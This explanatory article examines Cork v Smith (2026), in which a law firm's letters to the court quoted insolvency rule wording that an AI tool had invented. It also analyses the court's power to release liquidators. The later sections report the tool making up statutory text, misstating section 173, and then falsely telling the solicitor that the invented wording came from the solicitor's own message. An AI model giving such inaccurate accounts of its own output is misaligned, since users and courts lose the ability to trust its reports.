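# Cork v Smith: the AI-invented insolvency rule that Pinsent Masons cited to the High Court

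## What happened, and who was involved

*Cork v Smith* is a 2026 decision of the High Court in London about a law firm, Pinsent Masons, that quoted to the court an insolvency rule whose wording an AI tool had invented. The firm was acting for clients in a routine application when the court asked what legal power supported one part of the order they wanted. A junior solicitor put the question to the AI tool, and the firm's reply quoted the invented passage as rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016. When the court objected that it could not find those words in the rules, the firm sent a second letter, which the junior solicitor had also prepared with the tool. That letter misleadingly described the passage as a summary of several real provisions. On 22 May 2026 the judge published his judgment, Mullen, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), as a public admonishment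 of the firm and two of its solicitors.

The tool produced what is usually called a hallucination, which Mullen defines as false or misleading information that an AI generates and presents as fact. Both admonished solicitors accept that the two letters misled the court. Much else is less settled, because nobody cross-examined the witnesses, the junior solicitor gave no statement, and the judge stressed that he was making no final findings of fact against any of the lawyers. He described events as they appeared from the letters, the firm's internal messages and the stored record of the junior solicitor's conversation with the tool.

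### The application

When a company fails, or comes close to it, the law puts an insolvency practitioner in charge of its affairs. A liquidator closes the company down by collecting and selling what it owns and paying the creditors in the order set by law. An administrator takes over a company in difficulty and tries to rescue it or, if that is not possible, to get the creditors more than an immediate liquidation would. Lawyers call anyone in either job, or in one of several similar ones, the office-holder. The individual holds the appointment, not the firm where he or she works.

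That last point makes trouble whenever a practitioner changes jobs. Someone who has been liquidator of some companies and administrator of others cannot simply leave the files on a colleague's desk; each case needs a formal change of office-holder. The 2016 Rules offer a short cut. Under rule 12.36, where an office-holder dies, retires or is otherwise unable or unwilling to go on, the court can move some or all of the cases to a replacement in one transaction, if that is expedient. The result is a block transfer order. (Legal Cheek's *Pinsent Masons slammed by judge over junior lawyer's AI blunder* (2026) uses the phrase "bulk transfer" for the same thing.)

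Courts make these orders routinely, and a public notice follows in The Gazette, the official journal of record. On 8 March 2026, nine days before the date on the application in *Cork v Smith*, a district judge in Manchester made a block transfer order at the request of many practitioners, according to a notice in The Gazette's *Other Notices*. David Menzies, director of practice at the accountancy body ICAS, reviewed the Cork case in *AI in practice* (2026) and found nothing remarkable in the application itself.

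Judges normally deal with the applications on paper. Rule 12.38 allows a judge to consider the documents without a hearing and make the order immediately if they are in order and the matter is straightforward. Mullen describes this as part of a judge's daily "electronic boxwork", for which the court sets no time aside. The lawyers make no submissions and file no skeleton argument, the written outline that would ordinarily explain why the court has the power to do what they ask. There is no standard form of order, and some drafts include terms the court cannot grant. When that happens, the judge may have the court office write to the solicitors for an explanation or an amended draft.

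Usually no one opposes the application either, so the court hears from only one side. One exception is a case the law firm Mills & Reeve reported in *Hostile block transfer application dismissed* (2020), in which liquidators tried to take over other practitioners' appointments and the court refused. In a contested case, the other side's lawyers have good reason to look up a rule that hurts their client. Here the judge had only the firm's letter and his own checks to rely on, which is why Mullen thought the court "particularly exposed" to being misled in work of this kind.

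### The people

Pinsent Masons acted for the applicants, Anthony Malcolm Cork and Stephen Robert Leslie Cork. The respondent, Mark Smith, was the outgoing office-holder. He was moving to a new firm and wanted to give up a small number of administrations and voluntary liquidations (those that begin without a court order). He took no part in the hearing. The draft order also provided for his release, which would free him from liability for how he had done the job. The court can clearly set the time of an administrator's discharge, which is the equivalent of release for that office, but it is doubtful whether the court can release a liquidator in a block transfer. That doubt prompted the court's question.

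Three solicitors who did restructuring work at Pinsent Masons were involved. The most junior was a fairly recently qualified associate whom the judgment calls only "Lawyer A" or "LA". Lawyer A used the AI tool to research the court's question and draft both letters. The firm did not name Lawyer A in its evidence, citing the solicitor's junior status, its duties to an employee and the part more senior colleagues had played. It offered to arrange evidence from Lawyer A if the court wanted it, but Mullen did not take up the offer, so the court has never heard Lawyer A's own account. He thought it would be unfair to name Lawyer A without hearing from them first, and that doing so was not worth more of the court's time.

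Samantha Poulton, a senior associate who qualified as a solicitor in 2018, shared the day-to-day running of the matter with Lawyer A. Both letters named her as the contact, and the judge at first took her to be their likely author. She approved both letters. She said in evidence that she knew Lawyer A sometimes used AI but did not know they had used it here, and that she had not then heard of AI hallucinations. Steven Cottee, a partner since 2012 with more than 25 years' experience as a solicitor, was responsible for supervising the two associates. He approved the first letter, also without knowing that AI had been used. It seems that nobody told him of the court's objection to it, and he was not involved in the second. Mullen accepted that neither Poulton nor Cottee had meant to mislead the court.

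Julie Herriott, the firm's compliance officer, gave the court 59 pages of transcripts of Lawyer A's chats with the tool, along with the firm's AI policy. Claire Francis, the partner who chairs its Innovation and Change Board, wrote to the judge about the AI pilot and the safeguards the firm was adding. The judgment does not name the tool and says only that the firm was piloting it. Global Legal Post's *Judge admonishes Pinsent Masons over misleading letters drafted by junior lawyer* calls it a project that the firm was developing.

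The judge knew the field unusually well. According to his official biography, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Insolvency and Companies Court Judge Mullen*, he practised as a barrister in insolvency and company law, among other subjects, became an Insolvency and Companies Court judge in 2018, and is general editor of *Tolley's Insolvency Law*, a reference work for practitioners. He had looked at this chapter of the rules from time to time and knew that lawyers disagreed about releasing liquidators. He was surprised to see a rule that expressly settled the question, so he looked it up.

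### The sequence of events

Exactly nine weeks separated the court's question from the judgment. The dates below, all in 2026, come from Mullen.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March | Date of the application for a block transfer order. |
| 20 March | The court office emails the judge's query: what power is there to release a liquidator? Lawyer A begins asking the AI tool the same day. |
| 30 March | Pinsent Masons sends the first letter, which quotes the invented text as rule 12.37(5). |
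| 14 April | The court office replies that the quoted words are not in the rule, nor apparently anywhere in the 2016 Rules, and asks for an explanation. The firm's second letter bears this date. |
| 15 April | The second letter goes to the court. |
| 16 April | The judge orders a hearing, and witness statements from the writer of the letters and the responsible partner. |
| 7 May | The applicants' new solicitors, Irwin Mitchell, send the court a consent order in slightly different terms from the original draft. |
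| 8 May | The judge makes the block transfer order. |
| 18 May | Hearing on the conduct of the lawyers. Poulton and Cottee confirm their statements under oath. |
| 22 May | Judgment. |

The clients had their order ten days before the hearing, so the only question left was whether the court should take further action over the two letters. Pinsent Masons had its own barrister, Paul Mitchell KC, and told the court that it had already reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales.

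The court imposed no fine, decided not to take contempt proceedings any further and left professional discipline to the SRA. Mullen described Anthony Cork, whose witness statement supported the application, as "blameless", and said that he had no doubts about the integrity of any other party. Mullen's order of 16 April had required Cork to come to court and confirm the statement, because the two letters had left the judge unsure whether he could trust anything the firm had filed. The evidence showed that the firm's lawyers had used AI for the letters but not for the application documents, and the judge released Cork from attending. The clients suffered some delay and had to change solicitors. Pinsent Masons agreed to pay their costs arising from the court's query, including the cost of instructing Irwin Mitchell.

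### Three corrections to press reports

Several news reports describe the case in ways that the judgment does not support. Legal Cheek wrote that the firm had cited an insolvency rule "that did not exist", and City AM's *Top City law firm slammed for 'misleading' AI letters sent to court* likewise said that the judge had looked for the provision and found that it did not exist. Rule 12.37(5) does exist, but it deals with who may apply, and not with release. Where one of the outgoing office-holders is an administrator, the application must be made or joined by someone whom the law permits to seek that administrator's replacement. The wording that the firm attributed to the rule does not exist. Under that wording, the court could make such provision as it thought fit about a replacement, including "the release of the outgoing officeholder". The clients had applied under rule 12.37, so the number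 in the letter looked right, and a colleague who confirmed only that there was a paragraph (5), without reading it, would have missed the error.

The false material in Pinsent Masons' letters was legislation, not an invented case. Legal Cheek referred to "AI-hallucinated legal authorities", a phrase that can cover statutes but that many readers will take to mean court decisions, since made-up cases are the familiar form of this mistake. The first letter misquoted a statutory instrument, a form of law that ministers make under powers in an Act of Parliament. The true text is free to read on the government's legislation website, where rule 12.37 of *The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016* is headed "Application for a block transfer order". The judge checked the site and a practitioner's textbook, then searched the rules for phrases from the quotation and found none of them.

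Legal Cheek and City AM both called Mullen a High Court judge. He sits in the High Court as an Insolvency and Companies Court (ICC) judge, which is a different office. The Law Gazette and Legal Futures' *Junior solicitor used AI to draft misleading letters to court* both gave his office correctly. ICC judges are specialists who handle much of the court's insolvency and company work, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *High Court Masters, Costs Judges and Insolvency and Companies Court Judges* groups them with the other judges who deal with the High Court's day-to-day business. Until 2018 their title was Registrar in Bankruptcy of the High Court. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Alteration of Judicial Titles* (2018) said one reason for the change was to make clear to court users that a judge was hearing their case. It also noted that appeals from these judges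 go to a single judge of the Chancery Division, which handles business and property disputes. The mistake is easy to make, especially since Mullen's biography also records an authorisation to act as a High Court judge, but he gave judgment in *Cork v Smith* as "ICC Judge Mullen".

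## Whether a court can release a liquidator in a block transfer

The court's query of 20 March raised a question that Mullen said comes up occasionally and on which "there appear to be differing views". Pinsent Masons' draft order would have released Mark Smith from liability in all his cases 28 days after a notice in The Gazette. He would not have had to apply to the Secretary of State, the minister who makes some supervisory decisions under insolvency law. The court's power to release him in the administrations was not in doubt, but for the voluntary liquidations the statute appears to leave the decision to the minister.

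### Two offices, two routes

An administrator who leaves office, for whatever reason, is discharged from liability under paragraph 98 of Schedule B1 to the *Insolvency Act 1986*. The only question is when the discharge takes effect. If the administrator has died, it takes effect when notice of the death is filed with the court. If a lender, the company or its directors appointed the administrator without going to court, the creditors can choose the time, and which creditors have a say depends on how much money is likely to reach them. The discharge can also take effect "in any case, at a time specified by the court".

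Under those words, the court can set a date whether or not one of the other methods would otherwise apply, according to The National Archives' text of *Glint Pay Ltd & Ors v Baker & Anor*. Administrators also ask the court to use the power by itself, outside any block transfer. In *Mable Commercial Funding Ltd (In Administration), Re*, for example, Hildyard dealt with a January 2025 application by the administrators of a Lehman Brothers holding company for the court to fix the time of their discharge.

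A liquidator in a voluntary liquidation is also entitled to release, but under section 173 of the *Insolvency Act 1986* the timing depends on how the liquidator left office. A liquidator removed by the company's general meeting is released as soon as the registrar of companies receives notice. The same applies to one removed by the creditors, unless the creditors decided against release. The rules set the time for a liquidator who resigned. A liquidator removed by the court must apply to the Secretary of State, who decides when the release takes effect. This applies to a block transfer order because it is a removal by the court, and nothing in section 173 lets the court choose the time itself.

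| | Administrator | Liquidator in a voluntary liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Paragraph 98 of Schedule B1 | Section 173 |
| Who sets the time after removal by the court | The court; in some cases the creditors can do so instead | The Secretary of State |
| What the outgoing practitioner has to do | Ask for a date in the court's order | Make a separate application to the Secretary of State |
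| What the court can still do afterwards | Use its powers under paragraph 75, which cover misconduct by administrators | Use its powers under section 212, which cover misconduct by liquidators |

Section 173 requires the outgoing liquidator in a routine block transfer to apply to the Secretary of State for release. The same requirement applies to liquidators whose creditors removed them and decided against release, liquidators who lost their qualification to act, and some liquidators to whose release a creditor objected in time. Those situations all give an outsider an obvious reason to look at the case before the liquidator is freed from liability. A mere change of firm gives no such reason, so it is easy to see why solicitors would try to draft around the requirement, but the section makes no exception for liquidators who have merely changed firms.

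The court's email also mentioned section 174, which covers compulsory liquidations (those begun by a court order). Smith had none, but the comparison is useful. Under the 2020 text of *Part IV Winding Up of Companies Registered under the Companies Acts*, the Secretary of State again decides when a liquidator removed by the court is released. Yet the same section lets the court fix the time in three other situations: when the court itself appoints someone to replace the official receiver, the public official who often acts as first liquidator; when a court rescinds the winding-up order; and when the liquidator is provisional, meaning they hold office temporarily. Parliament evidently knew how to give this decision to a court, which makes it harder to argue that it simply overlooked the court in section 173.

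### One practitioner, two cases

Suppose a practitioner is moving to another firm and has two cases to hand over. She is the administrator of a struggling restaurant chain and the liquidator in a members' voluntary liquidation, where the shareholders of a solvent family company have decided to close it. A colleague applies to take over both cases. The judge makes a block transfer order on 1 June, and The Gazette publishes the notice on 10 June.

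On 1 June, responsibility for both companies passes from her to her colleague. For the restaurant chain, the order can also provide that her discharge takes effect on 8 July, 28 days after the notice, and she need do nothing more.

For the family company, she has to apply to the Secretary of State. Rule 5.14 of *The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016* requires the application to identify her and the company, give the circumstances in which she stopped being liquidator, and state that she is applying for release. She must also authenticate and date it. If the Secretary of State grants the release, she receives a certificate and the registrar of companies receives a notice. The form for that notice, Companies House's *Notice of release of former liquidator by Secretary of State* (2017), has a space for the reason for release. The release runs from the date of the certificate unless the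 certificate gives another date.

If the certificate is dated 20 August, she will have been free of liability for the restaurant chain for about six weeks while still exposed to a claim over the family company. If the shareholders had removed her at a general meeting instead, her release would have taken effect when notice was given to the registrar, and the Secretary of State would not have been involved.

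Pinsent Masons' draft would have given both cases the same date, 8 July in this example. A single date is more convenient when many cases are being transferred. An order made in Manchester in December 2024 removed one liquidator from more than 150 liquidations, and rule 5.14 is written as if it applies to one company at a time.

### What rules 12.36 to 12.38 provide

Rules 12.35 to 12.38 of *The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016* created the block transfer procedure, so they are the natural place to look for any power the court has to release liquidators in a block transfer.

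Rule 12.36 allows the court to make a block transfer order appointing a replacement as liquidator, administrator, trustee in bankruptcy, supervisor of a voluntary arrangement (a deal between a debtor and its creditors) or monitor of a moratorium (temporary protection from creditors). The rule requires the replacement to have the right qualification but does not mention release.

Under the first paragraph of rule 12.37, an applicant may ask the court to move cases to the High Court and back again, remove the outgoing office-holder, appoint the replacement, and make any other order "necessary or expedient in connection with" those things. For removal and appointment in voluntary liquidations, the rule refers to the court's existing power under section 108 of the Act to remove a liquidator and appoint another, and does not create a new one.

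Paragraph (4) allows an application by the outgoing office-holder, a joint office-holder, the proposed replacement, a creditor in one of the cases, the professional body that authorised the outgoing practitioner, or the Secretary of State. Paragraph (5), which Pinsent Masons misquoted, narrows that list when an outgoing office-holder is an administrator. The applicant must then be entitled to seek the administrator's replacement under section 13 of the Act or paragraph 63, 91 or 95 of Schedule B1, or must apply jointly with someone who is. A professional body without that entitlement, for example, could not apply alone. Paragraph (5) does not deal with anyone's liability.

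The remaining paragraphs are procedural. The applicant must tell the Secretary of State about the application on or before the day it is made, serve the outgoing office-holder, attach a schedule of the cases and file evidence of why the transfer is expedient. Rule 12.38 covers the judge's role in deciding the application on the papers, giving directions, dealing with costs and notifying creditors. It allows the judge to make "such order as the registrar or District Judge thinks just".

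### The catch-all argument

Two phrases in these rules might be broad enough to cover release. Rule 12.37(1)(e) contains the words "necessary or expedient", which the firm's second letter fell back on, and rule 12.38(1) refers to whatever order the judge thinks just.

The argument from paragraph (1)(e) is plausible. Removal is listed above it, and release ordinarily follows removal. The procedure is meant to deal with many cases in a single transaction, and much of that benefit is lost if the outgoing practitioner must then apply to the Secretary of State about each liquidation. An applicant could add that the Secretary of State gets notice of every block transfer application and so has a chance to object.

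Mullen was not persuaded. He read rule 12.37(1) as a list of what an application may contain. On his reading, paragraph (1)(e) lets an applicant request an ancillary order that the court already has power to make under other provisions, but does not give the court "a blanket jurisdiction" to make any order it likes. He thought rule 12.38(1) likewise adds no new powers and is there to let a judge settle the right order without a hearing. He suggested that the whole chapter is an administrative mechanism for asking the court to use powers it gets from elsewhere.

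His strongest reason is the conflict with section 173. If paragraph (1)(e) authorised release, a general phrase in a set of procedural rules would take away a decision that the Act expressly gives to the Secretary of State. Ministers made those rules under the Act, and rules made under an Act cannot ordinarily override it. Giving the Secretary of State advance notice does not resolve the conflict, because section 173 requires the former liquidator to apply and the Secretary of State to decide, and silence is not a decision.

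A definition that Mullen did not discuss also favours his reading. Rule 12.38(2) allows the judge, in a straightforward case, to make an order on the "substantive application", which rule 12.35 defines as the part of the application that seeks removal and replacement. The definition does not include the "necessary or expedient" orders. This does not settle the matter, because rule 12.38(1) is worded more broadly, but it suggests that the drafters saw those orders as secondary to removal and replacement.

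In the 2020 decision on a hostile application that Mills & Reeve reported, the court shared Mullen's view that block transfer does not enlarge what an applicant is entitled to. It regarded the procedure as a shortcut for cases where a practitioner can no longer act or does not want to, and refused to let the applicants use it to obtain something that properly belonged to an application under section 108. The case was about who could seek a hostile removal, and release was not in issue.

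Mullen left open whether the court has the power to release a liquidator in a block transfer and, if it does, whether it should use it. He said that he had not heard argument on the question, even though the applicants' barrister, Andrew Brown, had come to the hearing to help with any points of insolvency law. He set out his thinking only to explain why he had raised the query. His remarks do not bind later courts because he did not need them to decide the case. The order he eventually made on 8 May does not help either, because the judgment describes its terms only as "a little different" from the original draft and does not state what they provided about release.

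### What courts have ordered

Courts have made orders that are hard to reconcile with Mullen's reading. The Gazette's *Block Transfer of Appointments Between Office Holders in Insolvency Cases* gives the terms of an order District Judge Banks made in Manchester on 8 March 2026. The order removed the outgoing practitioner without his "being required to" apply to the Secretary of State under section 173(2)(b), and released him 14 days after publication of the notice. It expressly dispenses with the provision that would otherwise prevent the court from releasing him, and the notice identifies no power to do so. The list of cases also includes compulsory liquidations, to which section 173 does not apply.

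The order gave creditors some protection. It excluded any claim notified to the outgoing practitioner on or before the notice date, and it let any creditor apply to change the order within seven days of hearing about it. But creditors were to hear about it in the next routine report on their case, which might well arrive after the 14 days had run. A creditor could still apply then to have the release altered. Even so, nobody examines the liquidator's record under this arrangement unless a creditor complains, whereas under section 173 a request goes to the Secretary of State every time.

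The same waiver appears almost word for word in other Manchester notices in The Gazette, which suggests that solicitors have been working from a common template. A differently worded Manchester order of 18 December 2024, in The Gazette's *Block Transfer of Insolvency Cases*, had a similar effect. It released the outgoing practitioner as liquidator, administrator and trustee 21 days after the required notices went out, and its release clause did not mention the Secretary of State.

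Five days earlier, District Judge Banks had made the order covering more than 150 liquidations. Its terms, given in The Gazette's *Block Transfer of Insolvency Appointments*, provided for release 28 days after the advertisement, "or such later time as the Secretary of State may determine" under section 173(2)(b). Under the Act, a former liquidator has no release until the Secretary of State sets a date. The order kept a role for the Secretary of State, but it would release the former liquidator automatically unless the Secretary of State postponed the date.

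Other orders follow the statute. In an order of 12 March 2025, also in The Gazette, the High Court discharged the outgoing practitioner from his administrations 28 days after the advertisement but left his release from the liquidations to an application to the Secretary of State. The worked example above divides the cases in the same way. Pinsent Masons offered a similar alternative in both of its letters, which was to limit the order to the administrations. According to The Gazette's notice, an order of 8 July 2025 covering two receiverships and a compulsory liquidation also provided for release "upon application to the Secretary of State".

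A handful of notices is too few to establish a divide between Manchester and the rest of the High Court. The notices are also weak evidence of what the law is, because the applicants' solicitors draft these orders and judges usually approve them on paper, unopposed. A notice does not show whether the judge considered the power to grant release or overlooked the clause. No judgment or practitioner commentary published since *Cork v Smith* appears to have settled the question.

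Samantha Poulton, a solicitor who handled block transfers, said in evidence that a court had once declined to release liquidators in one of her cases, and that she had then searched the Act for an express power and found none. On other occasions she had seen courts grant that release. It was reasonable to suppose that those judges had some authority for the order, and the block transfer rules would have been a sensible place for it. So when Lawyer A reported finding an express power in rule 12.37(5), Poulton thought it plausible that her colleague had found what she had missed.

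## How the AI tool came to quote a rule that does not exist

Lawyer A's source for the power was the AI tool. The conversation began on 20 March and resumed on 30 March, after Lawyer A returned from holiday. Mullen's judgment quotes parts of it and summarises others. He was struck that the tool's side of the conversation read like the work of an intelligent human being, and that a great deal of it was plainly wrong or, at the least, extremely misleading.

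### A rule about court files

The errors started early in the chat, when the tool suggested rule 12.39 of the 2016 Rules to Lawyer A, who was looking for a source of the power to release liquidators. According to its answer, the rule expressly provided for block transfer orders and allowed the court to give whatever "consequential directions" it thought fit, and there was a strong argument that those words covered release because release was an obvious consequence of a block transfer.

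Rule 12.39 of *The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016* requires the court to keep a file of the documents in insolvency proceedings and sets out who may inspect the file or get copies. The office-holder, the Secretary of State and creditors may do so, for example, while other people need the court's permission. The rule has nothing to do with block transfers and does not contain the phrase "consequential directions". The number the tool gave was just past the block transfer rules, which end at 12.38, but the content it gave for the rule was fictional.

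The answer expressed doubt about what "consequential directions" meant, but none about whether the rule contained those words. Lawyers do argue about that sort of meaning, so a reader could have mistaken the answer for careful legal reasoning and started weighing the argument instead of looking up the rule.

### "What about 12.37?"

Lawyer A's next recorded question was "what about 12.37?", the rule named on the first page of the application. The tool replied that Lawyer A was right to raise the rule, which arguably gave a cleaner and more direct basis for the power. It then mentioned paragraph (5) for the first time, and described it as allowing a court making an order to add any consequential provision it thought fit, "expressly" including the release of the outgoing office-holder.

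The real paragraph (5) only restricts who may apply when an administrator is being replaced. In the tool's version of rule 12.39, the power to release was inferred from general words. Lawyer A then asked a short question that added only a rule number, and the tool's answer presented the power as express. The court had said it could not find an express power of this kind for liquidators.

The same answer contained a clue that something was wrong. It recommended telling the court candidly that rule 12.37 was "primarily directed at individual replacements rather than block transfers", and that its release provision did not reappear in rule 12.39. But *The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016* puts rule 12.37 under a heading about the block transfer of cases, and Pinsent Masons had just used it to apply for one. Mullen did not know what the distinction was supposed to mean. He agreed that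 rule 12.39 contains no release provision, but only because it is about court files. Nothing he quotes shows that Lawyer A queried the remark.

### Section 173, reversed

A little later, Lawyer A asked the tool what sections 173 and 174 of the Insolvency Act said. The court's email had named both sections.

The tool described section 173 as applying to compulsory liquidation, when it applies to voluntary liquidation. It also stated that a liquidator removed by the court gets release "at such time as the court may determine", but under the *Insolvency Act 1986* the Secretary of State determines that time. This second mistake concerned the point the judge had raised. If section 173 had read as the tool described it, he would have had an express power to fix the time of a liquidator's release and no reason to write to the firm. A mix-up with section 174 cannot explain the mistake, because that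 section also leaves the decision to the Secretary of State when the court has removed the liquidator.

Part of the answer correctly described the effect of release and the powers that the court keeps under section 212. Anyone with a general knowledge of insolvency would have recognised those points, which may have made the rest easier to believe.

Mullen was concerned that Lawyer A appeared to have asked the tool what the sections said instead of reading them in a reliable source. He thought checking the answer would have shown that the tool was "producing nonsense". Lawyer A had not yet asked for the exact words of rule 12.37(5), so reading section 173 at that point would have shown that the tool was unreliable before it produced the invented text.

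### A plan for the reply

The tool then proposed that the firm agree with the court that sections 173 and 174 contained no express power, but submit that rule 12.37(5), rule 12.39 and section 112 of the Insolvency Act together provided the power. The first point contradicted the tool's own account of section 173, which was that the court fixed the time of release.

Of the three provisions, the tool described only section 112 with any accuracy. Under *Part IV Winding Up of Companies Registered under the Companies Acts*, a liquidator, a creditor or a contributory (broadly, a shareholder) can ask the court to settle a question arising in a voluntary liquidation, or to use powers it would have in a compulsory one. The court may then make whatever order it thinks just.

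A lawyer could at least have built an argument on that, though a difficult one. Relying on the court's powers in compulsory liquidation does not help, because section 174 gives the court no power to release a liquidator it has removed. The words about a just order are broad, but relying on them would create the same conflict with section 173 that Mullen saw in the catch-all argument from rule 12.37.

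The tool also advised the firm to acknowledge that it was relying on the court's general powers and not on an express provision. This advice was hard to reconcile with citing a paragraph that supposedly dealt with release expressly. By the afternoon of 30 March, however, the tool was describing rule 12.37(5) as the sole basis of the argument, and the letter to the court said that the rule contained the express power.

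### The invented text

Also on 20 March, Lawyer A wrote, "tell me exactly what 12.37(5) says". The tool's reply began "Based on my general legal knowledge" and set out the invented text in bold type and quotation marks. Under this text, the court could make "such provision as it thinks fit" about matters connected with the replacement. There were two lettered examples, the release of the outgoing office-holder and the handling of ongoing proceedings or of matters arising from the conduct of the insolvency.

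The invented rule was a convincing imitation of real legislation. In Gatehouse Chambers' *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026), the barrister Lauren Godfrey observed that the tool had even formatted it to look like an extract from a statute. The wording also followed a common statutory pattern, granting a broad discretion and then listing a few things that it includes. The example about ongoing proceedings helped too, since nobody had asked about them, and a paragraph that dealt only with release might have looked suspiciously convenient.

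The invented text has two small flaws. It spells "officeholder" without the hyphen used in the 2016 Rules. It also refers to an order "made under this rule", although rule 12.37 deals with applications and the power to make a block transfer order comes from rule 12.36. Someone who did not have the rules open would be unlikely to notice either flaw.

Lawyer A seems to have expected to find such a power. In an email to Samantha Poulton that day, Lawyer A called the court's query "strange", because the firm's precedent documents covered both administrations and liquidations and the application had included all the usual provisions. Lawyer A gave the invented text as the answer in the email and did not mention the AI tool.

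### Five warnings

Directly below the invented text, the tool had advised Lawyer A to check it. Mullen quotes four more warnings from the afternoon of 30 March. By then the tool had drafted the letter, with the invented text in quotation marks, and both supervisors had approved the version that Lawyer A sent them. At 2.27pm, 17 minutes after the second approval, Lawyer A asked the tool again for the exact wording of rule 12.37(5).

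| When | Lawyer A's question | The warning | What the same answer got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March, time not recorded in the judgment | What exactly does rule 12.37(5) say? | The tool was not fully confident of the exact wording. Check legislation.gov.uk before relying on it. | It stated that the substance of the rule was as described. |
| 30 March, 2.27pm | The same question again | The tool could not verify the wording from a primary source. Check legislation.gov.uk before filing. | It repeated the invented text and stated that this matched its general knowledge. |
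| 30 March, between 2.27pm and 2.42pm | Please search for the rule | The tool had not been able to retrieve the text. Check legislation.gov.uk, or use Westlaw or LexisNexis, two legal databases. | It again stated that the wording matched its general knowledge. |
| 30 March, between 2.27pm and 2.42pm | Where did the exact quote come from? | The tool had not verified the wording. Check it before filing, in case the court finds a discrepancy. | It stated that the quotation came from Lawyer A. |
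| 30 March, 2.42pm | Should I change the wording? | Do not present a paraphrase as a direct quotation. Check legislation.gov.uk first, because courts check too. | It still attributed a release power to rule 12.37(5). |

Each of these answers referred Lawyer A to legislation.gov.uk, and the last added that checking would take only a few minutes. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026) treats the case as "less about AI itself than about process" and counts the failure to heed the tool's caution among the main mistakes. That is a fair view of how Lawyer A could have prevented the error.

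But the warnings understated the problem. The tool warned that the wording might be slightly off or that the rule might have been amended since, but never that paragraph (5) might be about something else entirely. At 2.27pm it also suggested confirming that the rule applied to all types of insolvency, and perhaps attaching a copy for the judge. Either step would have meant opening the real rule, but the tool made both suggestions as if the release power were in it.

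Even on that reading, Lawyer A had good reason to check. The rule was the "central plank" of the argument, according to the tool, and a solicitor who quotes legislation to a court needs to get the words right. Mullen assumed that Lawyer A did not look at the rule, which he said was the interpretation most favourable to them, and called the omission inexcusable. He struggled to see how Lawyer A could honestly have believed what they were telling the court if they had looked, found that the rule was different and sent the letter anyway. He made no final finding on the point.

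Godfrey, writing for Gatehouse Chambers, attributes Lawyer A's behaviour to automation bias, meaning that Lawyer A trusted the tool's output even when it included advice to check it. This is plausible, but it does not fit everything in the transcript. After both supervisors had approved the letter, Lawyer A went back to the tool, asked for the exact wording a second time and then asked where it came from, which suggests that they had begun to have doubts. But they put these questions to the tool, which could not produce the real text. Without Lawyer A's own evidence, any account of their thinking is partly guesswork.

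The tool itself suggested the search. When Lawyer A accepted, the reply began with a statement that the tool was searching, followed by one that it had not been able to retrieve the text automatically. The judgment does not establish whether the tool had searched for anything. The tool did offer to put the correct wording into the letter if Lawyer A copied it in from the legislation website. Lawyer A did not paste in the whole of rule 12.37 until 14 April, after the court had complained.

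### "Your own message"

After the failed search, Lawyer A told the tool they needed to know where the exact quote came from. The tool answered that it came from "your own message". It quoted the invented text as something Lawyer A had written when first explaining what the letter should contain, and said it had only copied those words into the drafts.

The tool wrongly blamed Lawyer A for the wording. It had generated the wording itself on 20 March, when Lawyer A asked for the exact text of the rule. Minutes before blaming Lawyer A, it had twice attributed the same wording to its general knowledge.

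The answer was partly true. Mullen accepted that Lawyer A, when asking for a draft of the letter, had told the tool to refer to the supposed power in rule 12.37(5). He does not reproduce that request, so it is unclear whether it included the full wording, which Lawyer A had in the email of 20 March. If Lawyer A pasted it into the request, the tool was right about the immediate source of the words in the draft but wrong about who had made them up. It is also unclear whether the chat of 30 March continued the earlier one. If Lawyer A had started a new conversation, the tool may have had no access to its earlier answer.

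The reply also stated, accurately, that the tool had not found or verified the wording in any primary source, which should have stopped the letter. If Lawyer A had not looked it up either, nobody had seen those words in the rule. Lawyer A could also have known that the tool's explanation was wrong, because they had asked it for the text ten days earlier and received the invented wording. It was not clear to Mullen why they failed to spot this.

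### From quotation to "paraphrase"

Lawyer A responded that the text was "more a paraphrase from other provisions". Mullen was not sure why Lawyer A said this, because the text had been treated throughout the conversation as the wording of rule 12.37(5). The judgment records no earlier mention of a paraphrase in the chat, and Lawyer A did not identify the other provisions. The firm later based its second letter on the idea that the text was a paraphrase.

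When Lawyer A asked whether to change the wording, the tool answered "Yes, absolutely" without questioning the description. It suggested that Lawyer A either check the legislation and quote the real text or, if there was no time for that before filing, remove the quotation marks and present the substance as a paraphrase. It strongly recommended checking and offered to redraft the letter once Lawyer A had the verified text.

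The alternative was bad advice because the tool's sample paraphrase still said that rule 12.37(5) allowed an order to provide for the release of the outgoing office-holder. A letter that used it would have made the same false claim about the law without presenting it as a quotation. Mullen noticed one improvement in the sample, which referred to an order made under "that rule", as a person describing a rule would write. The invented text had "this rule", the wording used within a rule to refer to itself.

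Lawyer A did not reply to the offer. The tool's last message came at 2.42pm, and Lawyer A sent the letter for filing at 2.51pm. In those nine minutes, Lawyer A seems to have removed the quotation marks from the invented text and changed nothing else about how the letter presented it. The heading still named rule 12.37(5) as the power to order release. The sentence introducing the text still ended with "provides as follows" and a colon. The words the tool had made up, including "this rule", followed in italics, set apart from the rest of the letter.

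## Why language models invent legal text, and how often

The AI tool made up a convincing insolvency rule, repeated it, and then told Lawyer A that the wording was Lawyer A's own. Researchers have seen all of these behaviours in large language models, the programs behind modern chatbots. The judgment does not identify the model or describe how the firm had set up the tool, so research on other models can only suggest why it went wrong.

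### Writing without looking anything up

A language model builds its reply a word or part of a word at a time, picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing (pretraining), then adjust it to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers. Unless they connect it to a search system, it does not open any document when it answers. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, a guide for biologists, explains that a fluent, confident answer can still be wrong because the model predicts plausible text and does not retrieve verified facts. The tool introduced the invented text with "Based on my general legal knowledge", which suggests that it predicted the text rather than retrieving it.

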